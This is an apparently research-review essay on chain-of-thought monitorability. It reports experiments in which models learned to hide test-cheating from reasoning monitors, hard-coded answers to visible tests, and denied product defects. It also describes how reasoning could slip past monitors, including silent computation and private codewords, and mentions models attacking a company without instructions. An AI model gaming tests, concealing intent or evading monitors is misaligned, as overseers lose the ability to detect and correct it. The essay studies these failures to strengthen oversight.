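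Imitation is not harmful in itself. A 1.7-billion-parameter student model averaged 35.6% across seven tests before training. Training it to imitate a stronger model that was given only the problem raised its average to 53.6%. When the same teacher was also given the solution, the student's average rose slightly less, to 51.2%.

In *Ring-Zero*, shorter reasoning did no apparent harm. After the first stage of training, the researchers took the model's shortest correct solution to each problem, had the model remove redundant passages, and trained the original base model on the results. Its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. The model had found the answers without help, so the shortened solutions may have kept the parts of the search that mattered. Restarting from the base model also removed numerical errors that had built up during reinforcement learning, so the gain may not have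 come from shortening the solutions.

Later, the researchers trained the same model to work within three length limits. It scored 91.4% on the AIME when it used an average of about 20,800 tokens, 90.8% with 8,100 and 68.8% with 2,400. On a harder contest, it scored 78.4%, 74.1% and 52.5% under the same limits. A strong model could thus shorten its reasoning by more than half with a modest loss of accuracy, although a shorter chain of thought may also give an overseer less to monitor.

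## Do models adopt the form without the reasoning?

A model complies superficially when its written reasoning meets the required standard but something else determines the answer. Suppose a developer requires numbered steps and asks for the simplest form of 16/64. A model that has seen this fraction many times may settle on 1/4 immediately, then write two steps that lead to it. Everything it writes is correct, but it would have given the same answer without the steps. A model that reaches 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and shows this in its steps, has a different fault, because a reader can see the bad method it used.

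One way to test for superficial compliance is to replace a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes, as it should if the reasoning determines the answer. Lin and colleagues' driving model passed this test, since its score collapsed when they swapped its reasoning for text that didn't match the scene. A scorer that reads only finished solutions can't run such a test, so it matters which features of the text affect its scores.

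### What reward models respond to

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated this with reward models that estimate how likely a solution is to be correct. They scored 32 solutions to each problem in several mathematics datasets, then removed or altered part of the reward model's input and measured how much each score changed.

Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing half of the steps changed them more, especially when it was the second half, and leaving only the boxed answer changed them most. The small effect of removing the question is odd, because nobody can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question. For example, a correct simplification of 16/48 to 1/3 is a wrong answer to a question about 16/64, but nothing in the solution itself shows the mistake.

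The researchers also had reward models choose the best of several solutions to each problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four problem sets. The stronger solver is a mathematics model with seven billion parameters that made 16 attempts at each problem, and the weaker one is a general model with one billion parameters that made eight. A different process reward model chose for each solver.

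| What the reward model saw | Stronger solver | Weaker solver |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

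Both reward models kept roughly four-fifths of their benefit when the question was withheld. The stronger solver's figures differ so little that chance may explain much of the pattern, but the weaker solver's gains are large enough to take seriously.

Xu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and not whether it answers the question. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and includes what has to be found, so a reward model can infer much of a missing question. The reward models also used the question when they had one. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions eliminated the benefit for the weaker solver, and changing the numbers in a question shifted the scores more than any other change to it. A good scorer should react this way, because a correct solution for the old numbers is usually wrong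 for the new ones.

More worryingly, replacing the question with an entirely different one affected the scores less than changing the numbers in the original question. Either change makes almost any solution wrong, so both should have affected the scores about equally if the scorer was checking answers against questions.

These reward models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and scored without writing out any checks. Fan and colleagues found that a judge improves much more at finding errors when it can write out its reasoning, so a better scorer is possible. But a developer who uses a scorer like the ones in this study may intend to reward sound steps and end up rewarding complete, well-connected working, which partly depends on form. The small model in *VeriGate* exploited a similar weakness in its scorer when it learned to write neat steps with headings but still got the geometry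 wrong.

A perfect checker of steps would solve only part of the problem. It would reject the neat but wrong geometry, yet still give full marks to a model that knew the answer to 16/64 beforehand and wrote valid steps afterwards.

### Orders about the chain of thought

A model can write reasoning for show only if it has some control over what it writes while thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents CoT-Control, a test of this control that the company released in March 2026. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing test, in areas such as science and programming, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The instruction might be to write entirely in lower case, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence.

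OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on instructions about the form of their reasoning. The leading models followed the instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains of thought. Models follow such instructions much better in their final answers, so the difficulty seems to lie in the reasoning. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the failures, since the models often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it.

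Three things affected how often models obeyed:

- **Length.** Models that reasoned for longer had less control.
- **Training.** A seven-billion-parameter model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during reinforcement learning on mathematics.
- **Size.** Larger models had somewhat more control, though the advantage tapered off among the largest.

Arithmetic may explain part of the effect of length. If a model follows a rule in 98% of its sentences and a single lapse counts as failure, it will succeed in about 67% of chains with 20 sentences but in less than 2% of chains with 200. A model can therefore score low on long chains even if it follows the rule in nearly every sentence.

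These results suggest that a model will often ignore an instruction about how to reason, which is discouraging for developers who want to prescribe a style. But people who monitor models' reasoning have reason to welcome this failure, and OpenAI calls models' low control over their reasoning "a feature, not a bug". A model that can't keep its reasoning in lower case when asked is unlikely to be able to fake a long, innocent-looking chain of thought.

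Neither interpretation applies to every kind of form, and a developer who wants numbered steps will probably get them. Most of the instructions in CoT-Control were unusual ones that would rarely have appeared in training, and OpenAI notes that models control some features of their reasoning better than others. Qi and colleagues' model, given only an instruction, reasoned in the requested language on 46% of contest questions. Hou's small model nearly always used the right layout after three examples.

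The two readings are also hard to combine, because training a model to obey any instruction about its reasoning would help a developer who wants a particular style but would remove the overseer's reassurance.

### Control has increased

The reassurance for overseers lasted about six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Shorter reasoning is easier to control, so comparing chains of similar length is fairer than comparing averages. But it may understate the change, because Astra can do the same work in fewer words than the earlier models.

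The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has seen a similar trend in the models it tests before release, as described in its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

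It isn't clear why control has increased. OpenAI found in March that reinforcement learning reduced control, but reported in November that such training can also increase it. These results may not conflict, because the March result came from one small model trained on mathematics, where following instructions about style isn't rewarded. Developers train their products on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following instructions.

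Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests this could be because Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought. Redwood Research confirms that Anthropic made such a mistake, but that doesn't show that the mistake caused the difference.

### Penalising bad thoughts

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the chain of thought, and the training reward fell when it found signs that the first model intended to cheat. Much of the cheating continued, but the chain of thought stopped showing it, so the second model could no longer reliably detect it.

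This is the most serious kind of superficial compliance, because the text met the monitor's standard while the model kept doing what the standard was meant to prevent. It also matches the calculation for the hypothetical coding agent that could rewrite its own tests.

Baker and colleagues penalised the content of the reasoning, which gives a model a direct reason to leave things out. A rule about numbered steps or a friendly tone gives no such direct reason. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found, in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, that training a model only in the style of its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing, even if the developer never intended this.

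The finding strengthens the case for avoiding training pressure on the chain of thought. Ten months earlier, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The finding supports that advice in particular. It also means that developers can't assume a style rule is harmless because it doesn't mention content. To find out, they need to measure what the reasoning reveals before and after training.

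### When the text has to carry the computation

A model's text can drift only so far from its reasoning, because the model needs the text to solve hard problems. Most language models are built as a stack of layers, and information passes up the stack once for each piece of text they produce. Each layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed. As Korbak and colleagues explain, a long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, since writing a result down is the only way to return it to the bottom of the stack. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard mathematics problem.

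Suppose a network could do ten steps for each piece of text, with each step needing the result of the one before, though real networks have no such exact limit. A calculation with 200 dependent steps would then take about twenty passes through the network, and the model would have to write something down after each pass to carry the result forward. These notes would be necessary to the calculation, and changing one would make the rest go wrong.

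Reasoning that a model uses to reach its answer can still include decorative text. In the line "Step 2: 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4", a later step may need the numbers, but nothing depends on the words "Step 2". A reward for form can change that label without affecting the calculation. It influences the reasoning more when it determines the order of the calculations or the language the model does them in.

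A model's need to write things down also protects an overseer less than it first appears to. The model has to record the intermediate results it will use later, but not why it wants them. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read their notebook. The plotter can still use it for train times and the price of eggs, as long as they don't mention the revolution. The notebook would reveal the plot only if the plotter needed notes about the plot itself.

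Korbak and colleagues expected this to hold for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, which usually take sophisticated planning. An incident in July 2026 gives them some support. Several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Yong and colleagues likewise found that reasoning stayed more informative on tasks that a model couldn't do without it.

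### How much models do without writing

What a model needs to write down depends on what it can do without writing, and that ability has grown quickly. AISI measures it with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网.

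Yong and colleagues cite an estimate by Gould and colleagues that the length of task models can do without written reasoning has roughly doubled every year. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, so Astra reached 40 minutes nearly three years ahead of that trend.

The figure for Astra may be too high. AISI's first estimate, when OpenAI released the model, was about 30 minutes. It came from a short period of testing, and AISI warned of possible contamination. Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, or close copies of them, in which case the model could have recalled the answers without working them out. Mathematics problems may also be a poor guide to how much planning a model can do silently in other kinds of work.

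Still, there is a general reason to expect silent reasoning to improve, because OpenAI found that it is linked to how well a base model predicts text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence on this link, also reports a strong correlation, and asks all leading developers to publish theirs.

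Pretraining directly aims to lower perplexity, so a developer who builds a better base model also makes written reasoning less necessary, even without intending to or putting any pressure on the chain of thought. This is a marked change from a year earlier, when OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) emphasised that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, though it also mentioned the worry that further scaling might weaken the method.

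### The dispute over Astra

Some of Astra's silent ability may come from its design. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of the network, which means that information passes through some of the same layers more than once before the model produces the next piece of text. This saves computing power, but it also lets the model carry a result back to earlier layers without writing it down. In the imaginary network above, passing through the layers twice would allow twenty steps for each piece of text instead of ten, so the same 200-step calculation would need half as many notes.

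The report alarmed many safety researchers. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies adopt the technique and take it further, they could produce models whose reasoning nobody can read.

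Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He agreed that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent than its predecessors.

The disagreement is partly about what caused the change, and public evidence can't settle that. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general ability accounts for only part of it, because it estimates that the trend pointed to 5 to 9 minutes of silent reasoning, well short of even the first estimate of 30. The commentary suggests other possible causes, including training text that now contains many discussions of how laboratories monitor reasoning. OpenAI's November study found that some architecture changes improve silent reasoning, so the critics are right that design can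 matter, but the finding doesn't show how much it mattered in Astra. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

Developers' options depend on the cause. If it is recurrent depth, they can agree not to use recurrent depth. If it is better text prediction, they would have to give up some capability so that models still need the reasoning, and few companies are likely to do that voluntarily.

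How much weight to give the loss is also disputed. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which Pachocki co-authored, asked developers to report monitorability and to weigh it alongside capability before training or deploying a model. OpenAI reported the decline but released Astra anyway. It defends the decision by saying that it doesn't rely on the chain of thought alone. Its monitors for Astra also have access to the model's actions, a combination that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical. OpenAI is also looking for ways to reverse the decline.

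In May, AISI warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) that oversight might erode. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What form supervision can still change

A rule about the form of written reasoning affects how a model reasons only where the model reasons in the text. Suppose a model solves 90 out of 100 problems when it has to answer immediately, and 97 when it can write out steps first. It needed the writing for at least seven of the 97. It could have had the answer to as many as 90 before it wrote the first step, and for those problems a rule about the steps would have changed only the presentation.

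How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. When a problem is much too hard for the model to solve silently, a prescribed form determines how it arranges computation it needs to do, so the form can help or hurt. When Shafique and Marchisio made a model do its mathematics in Swahili, it solved very few problems, and a loss that large is good evidence that the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answers. On a problem the model finds easy, the same rule may do no harm because the answer doesn't depend on the written steps.

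This makes it harder to interpret the finding that stronger models lose less accuracy when a developer prescribes the language of their reasoning. Stronger models may be more adaptable, or their answers may depend less on what they write. Zhao and colleagues' largest model gained 11 points in Bengali when it reasoned in that language, which suggests that its answers did depend on its written reasoning in that case. But when a strong model's accuracy barely changes, accuracy alone can't show whether the model has learned to reason in the prescribed form or only writes in it.

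A developer could learn more by combining two tests. The first is to force an immediate answer, as Ariel and colleagues did, to see which problems the model can solve without writing. The second is to plant an error in the prescribed reasoning and see whether the error carries through to the answer. If the model can answer the problem immediately and ignores the error, the form probably affects only how the answer is presented. The second test isn't conclusive by itself, because a model may also detect the error and correct it, which would show that it was using the text.

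A skilled student may see at a glance that 3(x − 4) + 5 = 20 gives x = 9, then write out the steps because the teacher gives marks for them. The steps show that the student can produce a valid derivation, and anyone who checks it can be confident that 9 is right, but they don't show how the student found the answer. Similarly, steps that a model writes after reaching an answer can justify that answer in mathematics, where the validity of an argument doesn't depend on when it was written.

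They are much less useful to an overseer who wants to know why a model acted as it did, or to a developer who wants it to follow a procedure. If a pharmacist fills in the form for a drug interaction check after handing over the drug, the form may be accurate, but the patient still took the drug home before anyone had checked it.

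## Can legible reasoning be trained without prescribing a style?

Numbered steps and fixed stages are guesses at what will make reasoning readable. A developer could instead reward a model when its reasoning is useful to a reader, and let the model work out how to write it. Researchers have measured usefulness either by how well a weaker model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones or by how much the chain of thought reveals about what the model that wrote it will do.

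### Writing for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) set up a game between two models from the GPT-4 family, a strong prover and a much weaker verifier. The prover solves grade-school mathematics problems, and the verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

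A prover that only had to convince the verifier might learn to write persuasive nonsense. The researchers therefore gave it two roles and used the prompt to tell it which one to play. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong ones that do. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
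2. They train a new prover, in both roles, against that verifier.

A trick that fools one verifier becomes training material for the next, so the sneaky prover has to keep finding new ones.

The reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. Above the average, a helpful prover's reward is the difference between the score and the average, positive if the solution is correct and negative if it is wrong. A correct solution that scores below average therefore gets −1, while a wrong one that scores half a point above average gets −0.5.

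A version that put correctness first worked less well. Its helpful and sneaky provers wrote in styles that even a very small model could tell apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles and could mostly succeed without checking the mathematics.

To test whether people also benefited, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily trained ones. They judged the helpful prover's solutions after the game about as accurately as those from before reinforcement learning, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. The training used no human opinions about readability, so writing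 for a small model had also made the solutions easier for people to check.

However, the game improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone, a loss researchers call the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues say they may have overestimated the tax, partly because they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but still readable.

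The researchers prescribed no style, but the choice of verifier affected how the prover wrote. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the game, the prover went straight to Shawna's age. Afterwards, it first "calculated" Aliya's age, which the problem had given. This might help a weak verifier, but a skilled reader doesn't need it. The prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about "useful notations" when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, and wrote accurate but hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover.

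The helpful and sneaky provers in the game are the same network with different prompts, so a developer who releases the helpful prover is releasing a network that was also trained to write subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. The study's design was flawed, though, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and fatigue or practice may have affected the results.

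### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason in any style and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. This would also keep training pressure off the first model's chain of thought.

Kim and Lee tested the idea with small models. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then kept it fixed. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of grade-school problems right, and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single model trained in a game like the original one scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that their version of that game gave the model no chain of thought before its proof, which may also have lowered its score.

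They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also only has to preserve the answer, so it can replace the solver's method with a more conventional one. Like any steps written after the fact, a translation can show that an answer is right, but an overseer would still need the solver's own chain of thought to learn how it reached that answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

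In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first point out that a chain of thought can help a monitor predict whether a program cheats only if the chain contains information about the program that the prompt doesn't. The standard measure of this is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

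They prove a limit on how much the chain of thought can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information about the behaviour)

If a chain of thought provides 0.005 nats of information about whether the model will cheat (one nat is about 1.44 bits), an ideal monitor that reads both the prompt and the chain of thought can be at most 10 percentage points more accurate than one that reads only the prompt.

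A chain of thought must contain information about the output for a monitor to detect misbehaviour from it, but that information isn't always enough. The chain of thought might reveal much of a program's text, such as its variable names and layout, without giving any sign that the program cheats. Developers can't measure information about every kind of misbehaviour in advance, so Anwar and colleagues reward information about the output as a whole.

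The follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turns this into a separate stage of training. For each prompt, the model writes a group of chains of thought, each followed by an output. The researchers then use the model's own probabilities to calculate how likely each output would have been after each of the chains:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own chain) − ln(average probability of that output after all the chains)] ÷ length of the output

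Suppose there are two chains and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both chains, the reward is ln(1), which is 0. The output was equally predictable from its own chain in both cases, but in the second it didn't matter which chain the model had written.

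The second case is common when a model doesn't need its reasoning. A model that can simplify 16/64 without reasoning will give 1/4 a high probability after almost any chain, so the rewards will all be close to 0. The method therefore provides the weakest training signal on the problems that are easiest for a capable model.

#### Concentrating on the least informative chains

A model could raise its average reward by making its clearest chains even clearer and leaving the obscure ones alone. To prevent this, the researchers cap each group's rewards at the 75th percentile. In a group of eight, roughly the best two chains receive the same reward, so widening their lead over the rest doesn't increase it.

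The cap improved both average and worst-case monitorability in every comparison on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a programming task, the cap reduced the share of cheating programs that a monitor caught from 47.7% to 37.4%, but it also reduced false alarms from 13.8% to 3.9% and increased the number of correct programs.

#### Making private codes expensive

The formula also has a loophole. A model could begin its reasoning with "Okay" when it is about to cheat and "Right" when it isn't. The first word would then predict the output very well, but only for a reader who knew the code.

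The researchers discourage this by penalising changes in what follows a given chain. They compare the trained model's probabilities with those of the model before this stage, using a measure called χ² divergence:

divergence = sum over possible outputs of (new probability − old probability)² ÷ old probability

Suppose the old model wrote an honest program half the time after a particular chain and a cheating one the other half. If the new model writes an honest program 90% of the time after the same chain, the divergence is 0.16 ÷ 0.5 + 0.16 ÷ 0.5 = 0.64. Training increases the weight of the penalty when the divergence exceeds a budget, which ranged from 0.2 to 1 in the experiments. The model can still change which chains it writes, but it is penalized for changing how often each kind of program follows a given chain.

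On difficult science questions, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 27.4%, lengthened the average chain of thought from 515 tokens to 1,931, and made the reasoning harder to monitor.

### Repairing the effects of rewards for short reasoning

Developers have a financial reason to reward short reasoning, because every token costs money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measures the effect on GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers first trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. When all eight answers in a group were correct, they also subtracted a penalty that rose from 0 for a response of median length to 1 for the longest. They then tried to repair the damage with the informativeness reward.

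A judging model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the AIME.

| Test | Stage of training | Median length in tokens | Monitorability score | Accuracy |
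|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Original model | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | After rewards for short reasoning | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | After rewards for informative reasoning | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Original model | 2,646 | 3.87 | 77.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | After rewards for short reasoning | 1,255 | 3.63 | 58.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | After rewards for informative reasoning | 1,637 | 3.69 | 64.2% |

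On GPQA Diamond, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On the AIME, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5% of the savings. Accuracy improved on both tests but stayed below the original level. Short reasoning had lowered the model's accuracy on the AIME by 19 points, though the paper describes the harm to accuracy as slight.

On one multiple-choice question about neural networks, the model trained for brevity wrote that many of the options were false, without explaining why, and picked the right one. After the repair, it chose the same answer but gave a brief reason for rejecting most of the others.

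Rewarding length worked at least as well here as rewarding informativeness. When the researchers gave the shortened model a small bonus for every token of reasoning, along with the reward for correct answers, its monitorability reached 3.70 on GPQA Diamond and 3.80 on the AIME. Its chains were 46% and 24% longer, respectively, than those from the informativeness reward. A developer who wants shorter reasoning might still prefer the informativeness reward, but these results don't show that it does more than restore missing text.

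The gains were small for a model that already wrote clearly. Applying the method to the original GPT-OSS-120B raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.84 and increased its median length by 44%. On the AIME, its score rose from 3.87 to 3.88. Accuracy fell by less than a point on GPQA Diamond and rose by 3 points on the AIME, which has only 60 problems. The original model was already close to the top of the scale, so the scale may be too coarse to detect further improvement.

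An overseer also needs to know whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning and matches its final output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which introduced the two ratings, states that they test neither. A clear and complete account can score 4 even if the model then does something else.

### Reasoning that had hidden the cheating

A programming experiment better tests whether the method makes reasoning more truthful. The researchers first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to pass a few visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its chain of thought. As in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to hide its cheating. It wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of these. The researchers then trained it further with either the informativeness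 reward or a length reward that produced chains of about the same size.

| Training | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass every test | Cheating programs caught | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after learning to hide | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informativeness | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Length doesn't explain this result. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but there was much less of it, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%.

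In one problem, the model had to write a function that converts degrees to radians, with visible tests for 90 and 60 degrees. Before the repair, it described the correct formula but then wrote a program that only returned stored answers for those two angles. Afterwards, one version still cheated but wrote in its chain of thought that it was "only handling these specific cases", and another wrote a correct program.

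The researchers also checked whether the new chains of thought affected the programs. They gave the repaired model's chains to the earlier, cheating model and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% using its own chains. The repaired model solved 48.2%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the reasoning, and the chains hadn't acquired a meaning that only the repaired model could use.

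A model could also make its output predictable just by writing the finished answer in its chain of thought. About a third of the chains in the programming experiment contained some copied code. When the researchers deleted the copied passages, the monitor still caught 35.6% of the cheating, so copying explains little of the gain.

The method also worked on a different kind of concealment. Researchers had trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that would punish it for reasoning about hiding them. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the informativeness training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of the conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials.

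#### When the reasoning doesn't decide the outcome

The results differed for harmful requests. The researchers asked monitors to predict, from part of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's chain of thought, whether its answer would be safe. The model had not learned to hide anything. On one collection of harmful requests, a monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the chains became shorter.

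The model less often wrote a plan to help with a harmful request and then refused, so its reasoning described its decisions better. But cutting the reasoning short had no more effect than before on whether the answer was safe, which suggests that the decisions didn't depend on the reasoning.

### Rewarding a monitor for being right

A more direct approach is to reward the model whenever a monitor correctly identifies what it did from its chain of thought. If the model cheats and the monitor detects it, the reasoning still earns reward.

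In 2025, MacDermott and colleagues tried rewarding a model according to whether a monitor was right. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes their gains as limited and inconsistent, possibly because a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning. The improvement may also be specific to the monitor used in training. Anwar and colleagues had more success with a similar reward, which gave +1 when the monitor was right and −1 when it was wrong, but found that rewarding informativeness could work as well.

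The direct approach also requires the developer to know which outputs are bad. Hidden tests can show this, but the approach doesn't prepare a monitor for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Rewarding informativeness doesn't require labels for bad outputs.

Neither approach shows that anyone needs to read the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, one of which is that the chain of thought provides information that the model's actions don't. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, among the studies that found it often does. In the programming experiment, however, the monitor saw only the chain of thought. The experiment shows that reasoning can become more informative, but a simple code search would have found 97.3% of the original cheating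 programs, because they compared their input with the values in the visible tests.

### How this fits with leaving the reasoning alone

Pachocki's rule excludes this method because the method rewards the chain of thought directly. But the rule is mainly meant to avoid rewarding reasoning for looking innocent, and the informativeness reward creates the opposite incentive.

Suppose a coding agent writes one of two chains of thought. If the chain describes a plan to rewrite the tests, the agent rewrites them with probability 0.9. If it describes an honest repair, that probability is 0.1. When the agent rewrites the tests, the first chain scores ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about +0.59, and the second scores ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about −1.61. The misleading chain therefore scores lower than the candid one, whereas training against a monitor favours silence about cheating.

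The method also gives the model no particular monitor to evade or style to imitate. Leaving the reasoning alone is not completely safe either, since Anwar and colleagues found that a chain of thought can become misleading without any pressure on it.

There are still reasons for caution. The reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so it measures whether the model can interpret the reasoning, not whether a person can. The penalty discourages new private codes but would preserve any the model already had, because it uses the earlier model's habits as the standard. The reward also doesn't distinguish information that matters to an overseer from information that doesn't.

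*Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three aims for this kind of training: improve even the least monitorable reasoning, preserve useful behaviour, and avoid making the model better at manipulating its chain of thought. The researchers built the first two into the training objective but say that no objective can guarantee the third.

They looked for signs of manipulation using part of OpenAI's CoT-Control test. The original GPT-OSS-120B followed the instructions about its reasoning 3.2% of the time. After training for short reasoning, it followed them 6.1% of the time, adjusted for chain length. After the repair, the rate was 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on the divergence budget. Rewarding brevity seems to have given the model more control over its reasoning, and the repair neither removed that control nor clearly added to it.

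The test can't show whether a model would conceal a plan for reasons of its own. The researchers also haven't established whether the gains would last through further training or hold up against a model that tries to evade monitoring. They expect both questions to matter more as models get better at reasoning without writing anything down.
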